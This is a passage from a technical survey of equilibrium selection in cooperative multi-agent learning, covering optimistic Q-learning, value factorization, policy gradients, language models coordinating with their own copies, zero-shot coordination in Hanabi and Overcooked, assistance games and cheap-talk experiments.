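*Q*(*a*) + *c* × (highest reward seen for *a*) × (how often *a* has earned it),

where *c* is a fixed weight. With a random partner and *c* = 10, agent 1 in the climbing game gives A a score of −6.3 + 10 × 11 × ⅓, or 30.3. B scores 17.7 and C 18.3. If (B, B) pays 14 or 0, the highest reward for B doubles but comes half as often, so B's score doesn't change.

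The method fails when the reward for the best combination is random too. If (A, A) gives 12 or 10, for example, the highest reward for A is 12, but it now occurs only one time in six, and A's score drops to 13.7, below the scores of both other actions. Matignon and colleagues developed a more robust version that uses this frequency to set the weight of the highest reward relative to the average. Their results show how often the agents found the best combination when each method's settings were tuned to each game.

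| Share of trials that reached the best combination | Penalty, *k* = −100 | Climbing | Climbing, partly random | Climbing, fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Q-learning** | 97% | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| **Optimistic** | 100% | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| **Hysteretic** | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| **Frequency-based, improved** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

The frequency-based method did best, but it works only in repeated games, not in tasks where actions also change the situation the agents face next.

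### Methods with a guarantee

Wang and Sandholm (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, gave the first algorithm that converges to a best equilibrium with probability 1 in any team game, including games with many states and random rewards. The agents estimate the average payoff of every combination of actions. They then play a simplified game in which combinations whose estimates fall within a margin of the best have payoff 1 and all others have payoff 0, and they narrow the margin as the estimates improve. In the climbing game, only (A, A) eventually has payoff 1. Against a partner who plays at random, A then has an expected payoff of ⅓ and the other actions have 0, so relative overgeneralization disappears. If several combinations tie for best, the agents settle on one by responding to samples of recent play.

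A drawback of learning values for joint actions is that every agent has to observe all the others' actions and store a value for every combination. In an example from Matignon and colleagues, with seven agents and six actions each, independent learners need 42 values per state between them, while a table of joint actions needs 6⁷, or 279,936. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* later gave a method that provably reaches a team-optimal policy, in a probabilistic sense, without agents seeing one another's actions.

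More recently, Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) applied the selection rules from the previous section to reinforcement learning in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They split learning into two parts. One estimates the value of each combination of actions in each state, including its effect on future rewards. The other treats these estimates as the payoffs of a small game and applies a rule such as log-linear learning to it. They prove that the rules' long-run guarantees still hold, so in a common-payoff game with many states, only the best policies remain as the noise vanishes.

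One learning rule requires an agent to know only its own action and reward. Each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent repeats its action, apart from rare experiments, while a discontent one picks at random. After a change, an agent becomes content with probability ε^(1−*r*), where ε is small and the reward *r* lies between 0 and 1. If ε is 1%, this probability is 100% for a reward of 1, 10% for a reward of ½ and 1% for a reward of 0. The agents can therefore leave a poor equilibrium without moving away from it step by step. But the proof requires content agents to experiment with probability at most εⁿ when there are *n* agents. With ten agents and ε = 10%, each would experiment on average at most once in ten billion rounds.

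### When each agent has its own value function

In larger tasks, neural networks replace the tables. A network that scores every combination of actions becomes impractical as the team grows, so many methods compute the team's value from one value per agent. QMIX, a widely used method from 2018, requires that the team's value never fall when an agent's value rises. Each agent can then pick the action with the highest individual value, and together these choices maximize the team's value.

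A function that never lowers the team's value when an agent's own value rises cannot represent the climbing game. The game requires agent 1's ranking of its actions to depend on agent 2's action, which such a function doesn't allow. If agent 1's value for A is at least as high as its value for B, the team's value for A must be at least as high as for B whatever agent 2 does. But when agent 2 chooses B, the payoff is −30 for A and 7 for B. If agent 1's value for B is higher, the same problem arises when agent 2 chooses A, since the payoff is then −30 for B and 11 for A.

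The network therefore learns only an approximation. If the agents explore at random, so that all nine combinations count equally, the approximation with the smallest squared error is as follows.

| Closest fit to the payoffs | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 4.25 | −17.7 | 4.25 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −17.7 | −17.7 | 4.25 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 4.25 | 0 | 5 |

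The highest fitted value is at (C, C), so both agents choose C. The fit underestimates the payoff of 11 because spreading the two large penalties over neighbouring entries reduces the total error most.

*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a similar effect in a climb game with a larger team, where the team earned a high reward only if every member chose the same demanding action. Networks that added up scores for every pair of agents ranked this joint action correctly. Networks that used scores for every group of three gave it a large negative value, even though they can represent more games. This is probably again because a large error on one rare entry made the total error smaller. A single network for the whole team failed to learn the payoffs in the time available.

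Weighted QMIX keeps QMIX's monotonicity restriction but gives more weight to combinations with high rewards, which is another form of optimism. QTRAN and QPLEX relax the restriction. They require only that the agents' individually best actions together form the team's best combination, which is possible in the climbing game. The agents must still try that combination often enough to learn its value. With five agents and ten actions each, uniformly random exploration tries any particular combination once in 100,000 rounds on average. *MESA* (2024) attributes the inefficiency of uniform exploration in climb games to the many suboptimal equilibria, which account for most of the rewarding experience.

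### Policy gradients climb the nearest hill

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of an agent's actions. They make an action more likely if it has earned more reward than the agent's current average, and less likely if it has earned less. The difference is called the action's advantage.

When all agents share a payoff and each follows the gradient for its own probabilities, their separate updates together make one gradient step that increases the expected shared payoff. They stop when no agent can improve the payoff by a small change of its own. Because the expected payoff is linear in each agent's own probabilities, no large change by one agent would help either, so the agents are at an equilibrium. This equilibrium may not be the best one, because the one they reach depends on where they start. In Hi-Lo, two agents that each start with less than a one-third chance of choosing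 High end at Low, much as in fictitious play.

In the climbing game, two agents that choose at random earn −3.4 on average. Agent 1's advantages are −2.9 for A, −2.2 for B and 5.1 for C, so its first step makes A less likely, even though A is its part of the best joint action.

A common design gives agents a centralized critic during training, a network that estimates the payoff of each combination of the agents' actions. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows why this doesn't solve the problem. The critic can learn the whole climbing table, including the 11, but each agent's update still averages the critic's values over what its partner currently does. The expected gradient is the same as with separate critics, and both agents move towards C. The agents of Claus and Boutilier that learned all nine values had the same difficulty in 1998.

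Optimism can help here too. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) changed one line of MAPPO, a popular policy gradient method, so that it replaces negative advantages with zero. If agent 1 tries A while agent 2 tries B, the reward of −30 no longer makes A less likely, but the reward of 11 when both try A still makes it more likely. They compared this version with MAPPO and two variants, HAPPO and HATRPO, that update agents one after another so that, in theory, no update makes the team worse. The table gives the average reward per round, converted from totals over 25 rounds.

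| Reward per round | MAPPO | HAPPO | HATRPO | Optimistic MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Climbing** | 7 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| **Penalty, *k* = 0** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Penalty, *k* = −25 to −100** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Steady improvement evidently doesn't prevent this failure, because a team that never accepts a worse result can't get from (B, B) to (A, A) through the lower-reward joint actions between them. Agents using two methods designed to increase exploration also earned only 7 in the climbing game and 2 in the harder penalty games. Agents that explore more are also less predictable partners, so extra exploration alone can leave the average rewards misleading.

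On 19 larger tasks, including the cooking game Overcooked and simulated robots with several agents controlling different joints, the optimistic method beat strong alternatives on 13 and matched them on the rest. It learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks because it ignores disappointing results. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it can still get stuck when random rewards are misleading. They suggest the hysteretic approach of shrinking negative advantages instead of removing them, but did not test this on random rewards.

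Optimism has been found to work less well in deep Q-learning, where the estimated value of an action includes the network's own estimate of the value of the best action in the next state. An optimistic learner corrects overestimates slowly, so they spread from state to state. In Overcooked, the most optimistic hysteretic learners had the highest value estimates and the worst results. Policy gradient methods largely avoid this problem because they measure advantages on fresh experience from the current policies.

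*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has each agent update its policy as if the others will choose whatever is best for the team given its own action. This optimism is justified when payoffs are identical, but only if the others are learning in the same way. That is not guaranteed when agents are paired with partners they did not train with.

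### Tasks that one agent can finish alone

The problem persists in later algorithms. *QSIM* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce overestimation in team Q-learning, still uses the climbing game as a test and notes that many algorithms get stuck at the game's safer outcomes.

In more realistic tasks, the safe action is often to work alone. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available. Working alone resembles action C in the climbing game, which never leads to a penalty whatever the partner does, while a joint plan fails if the partner is still experimenting. This tendency also makes good benchmark scores harder to interpret, because many generators of cooperative test tasks check only that a solution exists, and a task that one agent could complete alone passes that check. *Certifying cooperation* instead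 generates tasks with a solver that also certifies what kind of cooperation each one requires.

Developers have also begun to use reinforcement learning to train language models jointly to collaborate, as in MAPoRL, a 2025 method. Relative overgeneralization doesn't depend on how an agent represents its actions, so it can affect these models too. If training rewards each model for the team's average result over many sampled replies from its partners, a reply that works fairly well with most of those samples can earn a higher reward than one that works very well only with the right partner reply.

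Unlike the learners above, pretrained models don't start by choosing at random. In the climbing game, two agents that begin by choosing A 70% of the time, and otherwise pick B or C equally often, earn most from A and will move towards the best equilibrium. If they begin by choosing A only 50% of the time, they earn most from C. Pretraining could therefore solve the problem or make it worse, depending on which actions it leads the models to favour at first.

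## Identical copies, unfamiliar partners and human-AI pairs

The learners in the previous section mostly had separate policies and trained with the partners they would later work with. Deployed systems often differ on one of these points. A company may run the same policy on every robot in a fleet, or an agent may have to work with a partner it has never met, such as another company's agent or a person.

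### One policy for every agent

Developers often train a single policy for a whole team, because this pools the agents' experience and leaves far fewer combinations of policies to search. Such a policy is locally optimal if no small change to it, adopted by all the agents at once, would raise the shared payoff. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that interchangeable agents who all follow a locally optimal policy are in a Nash equilibrium. None of them can gain by changing its own policy alone, however large the change.

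To see why, suppose one agent could gain *g* by always choosing some action X, and suppose each of the *n* agents instead switches to X with a small probability ε. The chance that exactly one agent switches is about *n*ε, and the chance that two or more do is on the order of ε². When ε is small enough, the expected gain of about *n*ε*g* from single switches outweighs any loss from several agents switching together. This small joint change therefore raises the expected payoff, so the original policy wasn't locally optimal.

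The equilibrium need not be good. In Hi-Lo, always choosing Low is a locally optimal shared policy, and gradual training ends there if the policy initially chooses High with probability less than one third.

A shared policy does worst when the agents have to do different things. If the two repair crews from the first section share a policy, they can do no better than toss coins, which separates them half the time, while assigned roles would always separate them. By the theorem, retraining one crew alone can't improve on the coin tosses. But if one crew goes north with probability ½ + δ and the other with probability ½ − δ, for some small δ, their success rate rises to ½ + 2δ². Emmons and colleagues proved that, apart from some degenerate games, small changes by several agents at once can improve a locally optimal shared policy if and only if it involves randomizing.

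They also searched for the best shared policy in randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. The best policy involved randomizing in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on their size. A single run of a learning method often missed it, succeeding as little as 24% of the time in the harder settings, while the best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time.

Sometimes the best shared policy is a dominated equilibrium. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They get 1 if all choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If the robots must all follow the same policy, they can try for the higher payoff by each choosing *b* with probability one tenth and *c* otherwise, but this works only 39% of the time. They should all choose *a* unless the higher payoff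 is above about 2.58. If someone could assign the roles, one *b* and nine *c* would be better whenever it paid more than 1.

Copies of the same policy can behave differently as long as they differ in some way the policy can use, and a serial number could be enough. For example, two taxis with the same program will split up if they start in different places and the program sends each to the nearest passengers.

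### Language models that play their own copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models in games against copies of themselves. Each copy knew the others were the same model, but the copies could not communicate and played only once. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not be mistaken for coordination. They scaled payoffs so that −1 is the worst joint outcome, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 the best joint outcome.

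There were seven kinds of two-player games, with two to ten actions. Some, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, involve conflicting interests. The closest to common-payoff games are those in which both players gain by choosing the same action or both gain by choosing different ones.

The two commercial models in the study did well. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. The other 11 were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Many did fairly well when the players had to make the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose differently, which means the copies usually made the same choice. Larger open-weight models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

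GPT-5.6 Luna also scored high in the games that require different actions. Copies with the same policy and the same information can't do better than randomizing independently in such a game, so there must have been some difference between the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues ran them as player 1 and player 2, and if each copy could see its player number in the prompt, a rule such as "player 1 takes the first option" would have worked. The high scores may therefore come from using roles rather than from an ability to coordinate without them.

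In the team games, two teams of two or three copies played each other, and the score depended on the total payoff of both teams. With two actions, the two best models scored only 0.13 in the coordination game, and most models scored below 0. With three actions, scores fell below 0 for nearly every model in nearly every game, and one of the two best models fell to −0.12. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that more actions make it harder to form beliefs about how teammates will divide themselves. Small models may also have trouble reading the larger payoff tables. The researchers left the two commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, so the results don't show how the strongest models would do in teams.

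### Levers that nobody can tell apart

Identical copies share a policy, but agents from different developers, or from separate training runs of the same program, may have learned incompatible policies. Researchers call working with a new partner on the first attempt *zero-shot coordination*. They measure it by comparing an agent's results with the partners it trained with (self-play) to its results with partners from separate training runs (cross-play).

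*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they receive its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time, but another pair will probably settle on a different one. Agents from different pairs match about one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average.

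If nothing distinguishes the nine levers, two strangers should both pull the tenth, even though this equilibrium is Pareto-dominated. The reasoning is the same as for the three 10s and the 9 in the section on focal points. Agents trained together by ordinary self-play never learn this solution, because they have no reason to accept a payoff of 0.9.

The tenth lever is the right choice only if the partner reasons the same way. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent that expects to meet ordinary self-play agents should pull one of the other nine levers at random, because those agents never pull the tenth.

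Strangers should also choose differently in the penalty game from the previous section, where matching on A or C gives 10, matching on B gives 2, and mixing A and C gives the penalty *k*. Agents that train together can learn to match on A or on C, so ending at B is a failure for them. Strangers who can't tell A from C and both avoid B will match only half the time, for an average payoff of (10 + *k*)/2. B is better once *k* is below −6. With a penalty of −100, B gives 2, while choosing between A and C gives −45 on average.

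### Other-play and its remaining ties

Hu and colleagues' training method, *other-play*, builds this reasoning into the learning process. The designer supplies the game's symmetries, which are the relabelings that leave everything about the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. In each training episode, the program relabels the game at random, separately for each agent. Self-play looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected payoff *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximizes the average of

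*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all the symmetries φ. Two agents can no longer rely on "the third lever", because the lever that is third for one is usually not third for the other. The 0.9 lever remains the 0.9 lever under every relabeling, so the agents learn to pull it.

Hu and colleagues argued that if designers can agree on a training method but not on labels, the best they can do is agree on other-play. Treutlein and colleagues found that this argument has a gap, because other-play may have several best policies that don't work together.

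Their example has two levers and two rounds. Matching earns 1 in each round, a mismatch loses 1, and each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. The players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Either plan earns ½ on average. If one player has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they always mismatch in the second round after matching in the first, and they average −½. In the experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, some training runs learned to repeat and others learned to switch.

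One remedy is for all designers to use the same tie-breaking rule. Treutlein and colleagues had each designer train up to 32 policies, score them with a fixed function, and keep the one with the highest score. They proved that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal when designers share a method but not labels. In their tests, the agents coordinated almost perfectly. Yet they consider this solution unsatisfactory. The scoring function was a randomly generated neural network, so agreeing on it is as arbitrary as agreeing on a lever, and designers who can do that may as well agree on what to do in the game.

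They propose letting designers share general ideas, such as "prefer simple plans", but not code or random seeds. A preference for simplicity would favor repeating over switching. They concede that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague. Focal points raise much the same difficulty, since a reason for singling out an option helps only if the partner will think of it too.

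### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They play cards in five colors, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and have a limited supply of hints about the color or number of each other's cards. A player can also use a hint as a code, for example to mean "play your newest card". Many codes work equally well as long as both players know them, so choosing a code is a lever game with very many levers.

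Hu and colleagues trained 12 two-player agents with each of four methods. The first was the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong existing method. The second added other-play, with the colors relabeled at random. The third instead added an extra task in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are playable, and the fourth added both.

| Average score out of 25 | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
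| **Simplified Action Decoder** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **With other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **With card prediction** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **With both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't predict how an agent will do with a new partner. The cross-play failures are miscoordination, not dominated equilibria, because each agent has learned an excellent set of conventions that its new partner doesn't share. In one pair, an agent hinted at a color to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

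Other-play alone helped less than card prediction, which doesn't use symmetry. Hu and colleagues noticed that relabeling the colors still allows secret codes that treat all colors alike, such as using any color hint to mean "play your fifth card". Treutlein and colleagues add that ties between equally good policies may explain part of the gap between self-play and cross-play that other-play left.

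Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On the same deck of cards, the other-play agent's score was higher 15 times, tied twice and lower three times. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so a good score with such similar partners is weak evidence that an agent can work with people.

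The gap persists with newer training methods. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) compares agents on a smaller version of Hanabi with three colors and three ranks. It reports that standard agents' scores fell sharply in cross-play, while the scores of agents trained to be averse to strategic risk fell less.

Language models, by contrast, evidently lose few points to clashing conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Hanabi in teams of two to five. When two different models played together, their score was between the scores that the weaker and the stronger model got with their own copies, possibly because all these models learned about Hanabi from similar human writing and so start with similar conventions. The best models averaged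 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people and more than 23 for the best specialized programs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher.

### Cooking with people

Assuming perfect play from an opponent is safe in a competitive game, because the opponent's mistakes only help, but assuming perfect play from a partner in a common-payoff game can lead to poor results. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each soup.

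Carroll and colleagues used a cooking game to compare agents trained with other AI agents and agents trained with a model that imitated recorded human play. Those trained with AI agents did extremely well with each other but much worse with people. In a study with 60 people and five kitchen layouts, the agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three layouts and about as high as the best of them in the other two.

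Some failures came from clashing conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, each self-play agent had learned to walk either clockwise or counterclockwise, and it kept colliding with people going the other way until the people gave in. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents had learned to use only one, so an agent would wait for its partner to deliver the soup from that pot while the person was filling the other. People adapted somewhat to these habits, which probably explains why the differences between the agents were smaller with people than in simulations.

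Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, which would make self-play more useful. Natasha Jaques and others later found that this does help. But *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it isn't enough. In one task, two agents had to meet at one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained in self-play with many different goal positions coped well with new positions. When the partner was unfamiliar too, they earned only about half as much reward as an agent that had also trained with a variety of partners.

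Zhang and colleagues first train a population of agents in many randomly generated kitchens. They then train a new agent to work with all of them, again in many kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, pairs with this agent earned more than pairs with any of five rivals, even though four of the rivals had trained in those kitchens and it had not. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

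Other recent studies show that human-AI pairs still work together differently from pairs of people or pairs of AI agents. In a study with 40 people, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that human-AI pairs generally scored lower than pairs of AI agents, and attributed this to differences in the people's experience. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) followed pairs over several rounds of Overcooked. Pairs of people improved as they worked out a shared strategy, but the performance of human-AI pairs stayed constant, even though the people increasingly delivered the dishes and left the onions to the AI. When scores stay constant, the average doesn't show whether a pair has nothing left to learn or has settled on a division of labor that neither partner can improve alone.

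### When only the human knows the payoff

Both partners in Overcooked know what counts as success, but in an *assistance game*, a common-payoff game between a human and a machine, only the human knows the payoff. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced this model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because they share the payoff, the machine has a reason to learn what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it.

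In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The robot watches the human make two items, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, they are worth 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 on her own turn, she raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

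This works because the robot reads "one of each" as "I value both about equally". Suppose the robot instead takes two paperclips to mean that the human wants staples, and two staples to mean that she wants paperclips. The human's best reply is then to make the items she *doesn't* want, unless she values both about equally, and the robot's best reply is to keep reading them that way, so this backward code is also an equilibrium. If all values of θ are equally likely, its average payoff is 68.3, compared with 69.3 for the natural code, so it is Pareto-dominated.

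A mismatch between codes is far worse than either equilibrium. If a human who values only staples makes two of them and the robot uses the backward code, the robot tries to give her what she wants but makes 90 worthless paperclips. The total value is 2 instead of 92.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized this problem and left it to later work. They showed that finding the best pair of policies is much easier than in most games with private information, because the robot only needs to track the current state and its beliefs about the human's preferences. But they noted that this pair represents what the human and robot could achieve with perfect coordination beforehand, and that nobody can program the human.

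Earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer possible goals, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives learning rules that let a human and an assistant approach a fixed fraction of the best joint policy's reward through repeated interaction, without central control. The rules cover both players, but a real person may learn differently. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the usual assumption that both players know the robot's initial beliefs, so the human can work out what the robot will conclude from each action. People who use an AI system rarely know this much about it.

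### Teaching a robot that expects to be taught

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot is wrong about how a human behaves. A *literal* human does what is best for the task at hand, while a *pedagogic* human chooses actions to inform a robot that assumes she is literal. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is pedagogic.

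In their example, the robot has to learn whether people may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially thinks grass is as likely to be allowed as forbidden, and then sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot concludes that there is a one in three chance that grass is allowed. A pedagogic robot concludes that grass is certainly forbidden, because a pedagogic human would have walked on it if it were allowed.

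Suppose the robot later has to choose between the grass and the pavement. Crossing the grass earns 3 for both of them if it is allowed and loses 1 if it is forbidden, while taking the pavement earns nothing. After seeing the human on the pavement, a literal robot still crosses the grass, but a pedagogic robot takes the pavement.

| Average shared payoff | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
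| **Literal human** | 1 | 0.75 |
| **Pedagogic human** | 1 | 1.5 |

The human and the robot have the same goal in all four cases. The worst result occurs when a literal human meets a pedagogic robot, which mistakes a route the human picked at random for a lesson. The table is also a common-payoff game in which both being literal is a dominated equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone, but they would earn 1.5 if both were pedagogic. They can reach that payoff without a loss if the human starts teaching first and the robot then begins to expect it. If the robot changes first, the payoff drops to 0.75 until the human follows.

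Milli and Dragan proved that this ranking holds in every common-payoff game, apart from possible ties. Write *H*₀ and *R*₀ for the literal human and robot, and *H*₁ and *R*₁ for the pedagogic ones. Then

*u*(*H*₁, *R*₁) ≥ *u*(*H*₁, *R*₀) ≥ *u*(*H*₀, *R*₀) ≥ *u*(*H*₀, *R*₁).

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best reply to a pedagogic human. The second holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, and the third because the literal robot is the best reply to a literal human. So for a designer who doesn't know which kind of human the robot will meet, wrongly assuming a literal human is never worse than wrongly assuming a pedagogic one.

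Tests on human data favored the literal robot even more strongly. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid where some colors of tile were safe and others lost them points. All of them earned points for their own route, but some also knew that another person would see the route and learn from it. Milli and Dragan used simulated robots to infer from the routes which colors were safe. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not trying to teach than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

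The pedagogic robot relied on a model of teaching that described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations, this much variation among teachers reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's, but it explains only part of the shortfall with real people. Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's routes better did not help either. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better at predicting what people do and yet worse for inferring what they want. They suggest that designers might do better to build simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

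## Talking, taking turns and following a plan

In most of the games so far, players chose simultaneously, without talking or agreeing on a plan. Groups outside the laboratory can often talk first, act in turn, add members gradually or follow instructions written in advance. Any of these can bring a group to its best equilibrium, but each works only under certain conditions.

### When a promise is informative

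Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind no one. Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, used this stag hunt to argue that a listener may learn nothing from cheap talk. His objection helped change Harsanyi's mind about payoff dominance.

| Payoffs (hunter 1, hunter 2) | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
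| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hunter should hunt stag only if she is more than 87.5% sure that the other will too. As in the earlier stag hunt, even a hunter who plans to hunt hare wants the other to hunt stag, because in this game she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would therefore promise to hunt stag whether or not she planned to do it.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin defended cheap talk by arguing that the promise is *self-committing*, meaning the sender wants to keep it if she expects the listener to believe it. In this game she then gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. Aumann objected that the promise is not *self-signaling*, because the sender wants the listener to believe it whether or not she plans to keep it.

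The objection doesn't apply to Hi-Lo, as explained in the section on risk dominance, or to any other two-player common-payoff game. If the sender has settled on action *b*, a listener who knows this will choose the reply that maximizes *u*(*b*, reply), which is also the sender's payoff. She therefore can't do better by lying.

### Players can still ignore every message

Honest messages don't remove the bad equilibrium. Suppose two Hi-Lo players each announce "High" or "Low" before choosing, but both then choose Low regardless of the announcements. Neither can gain by changing their announcement, because the other ignores it, and neither can gain by choosing High alone. For the same reason, every equilibrium of the game without messages remains an equilibrium when messages are added.

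Messages make a bad equilibrium easier to leave. Suppose everyone in a large population says "hello" and chooses Low, whatever greeting they hear. A few newcomers say "ahoy" instead, and choose High with anyone who also says "ahoy" and Low with everyone else. They earn 1 with the old members and 2 with each other, so their strategy can spread without causing any mismatches. Theorists call this a secret handshake. It works only if nobody already uses the new message and the old members don't change their choice when they hear it.

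Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, cite a proof by Yong-Gwan Kim and Joel Sobel that the efficient outcome is the only stable outcome of a simple process of this kind in two-player games with common interests.

### Do people keep their promises?

In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) added messages to their stag hunt from the section on laboratory groups. Without messages, no pair had hunted stag together in the last 11 rounds. Charness (2000) reports in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that pairs hunted stag together 53% of the time when one player could announce a choice and 90% when both could.

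These results do not fully test Aumann's objection, because hare paid 800 whatever the partner did, so a hare hunter had nothing to gain from a false promise. Clark, Kay and Sefton used a version in which hare paid 900 if the partner hunted stag and 700 otherwise. After both players had announced stag, they hunted it only 50% of the time, compared with 96% when the same researchers used Cooper and colleagues' payoffs. Aumann's distinction evidently mattered, but messages still helped. Players hunted stag 42% of the time with messages and 19% without.

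Charness found a much stronger effect in Barcelona. In each pair, one student marked on a slip of paper which action she intended to take, and then both students chose. Across three stag hunts with Aumann's structure, 95% of senders announced stag, and both players hunted it in 86% of pairings, compared with 16% without messages. Charness also tested Clark and colleagues' payoffs, and both players hunted stag in 84% of pairings, so the payoffs don't explain why the two studies disagree. Clark and colleagues let both players send messages, which may be harder to interpret, and participants in the two studies may also have expected different things of their partners.

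Farrell suggested that Aumann's argument is most convincing if the sender chooses her action before her message. To test this, Charness had senders in one of the three hunts record their action first. Both players hunted stag in 38% of these pairings, compared with 88% when the message came first and 13% without messages. Listeners may have had in mind that a sender who has already chosen hare can use the message only to mislead, though in theory the order shouldn't matter, since the listener sees only the message either way.

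Putting a promise in writing was not enough to make the students keep it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same kind of slips, senders promised to cooperate 71 times but did so only seven times.

### One speaker or several

In Cooper and colleagues' stag hunt, two-way messages worked better than one-way messages, probably because each player needed reassurance about the other. Two-way messages can be worse when the players have to do different things. If only one of the two repair crews can speak, it announces "north" and the other goes south. If both must announce a site at the same time and choose at random, they name different sites half the time and can go where they said. Otherwise they must choose at random again, so they go to different sites only 75% of the time overall.

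Ellingsen and Östling reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (2009), using the level-k model, in which each player assumes that others reason one step less. In symmetric games with two players and two actions, they find that one-way messages never make an equilibrium less likely, while two-way messages raise payoffs further in some games and lower them in others.

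Blume and Ortmann tested messages in larger groups. Groups of nine played either the median game or the minimum-effort game for eight rounds. Before each round, all nine players sent a number from 1 to 7 and saw how many had sent each number. A player could earn at most $10.40.

| Groups of nine | Groups with most players on 7 by the end | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
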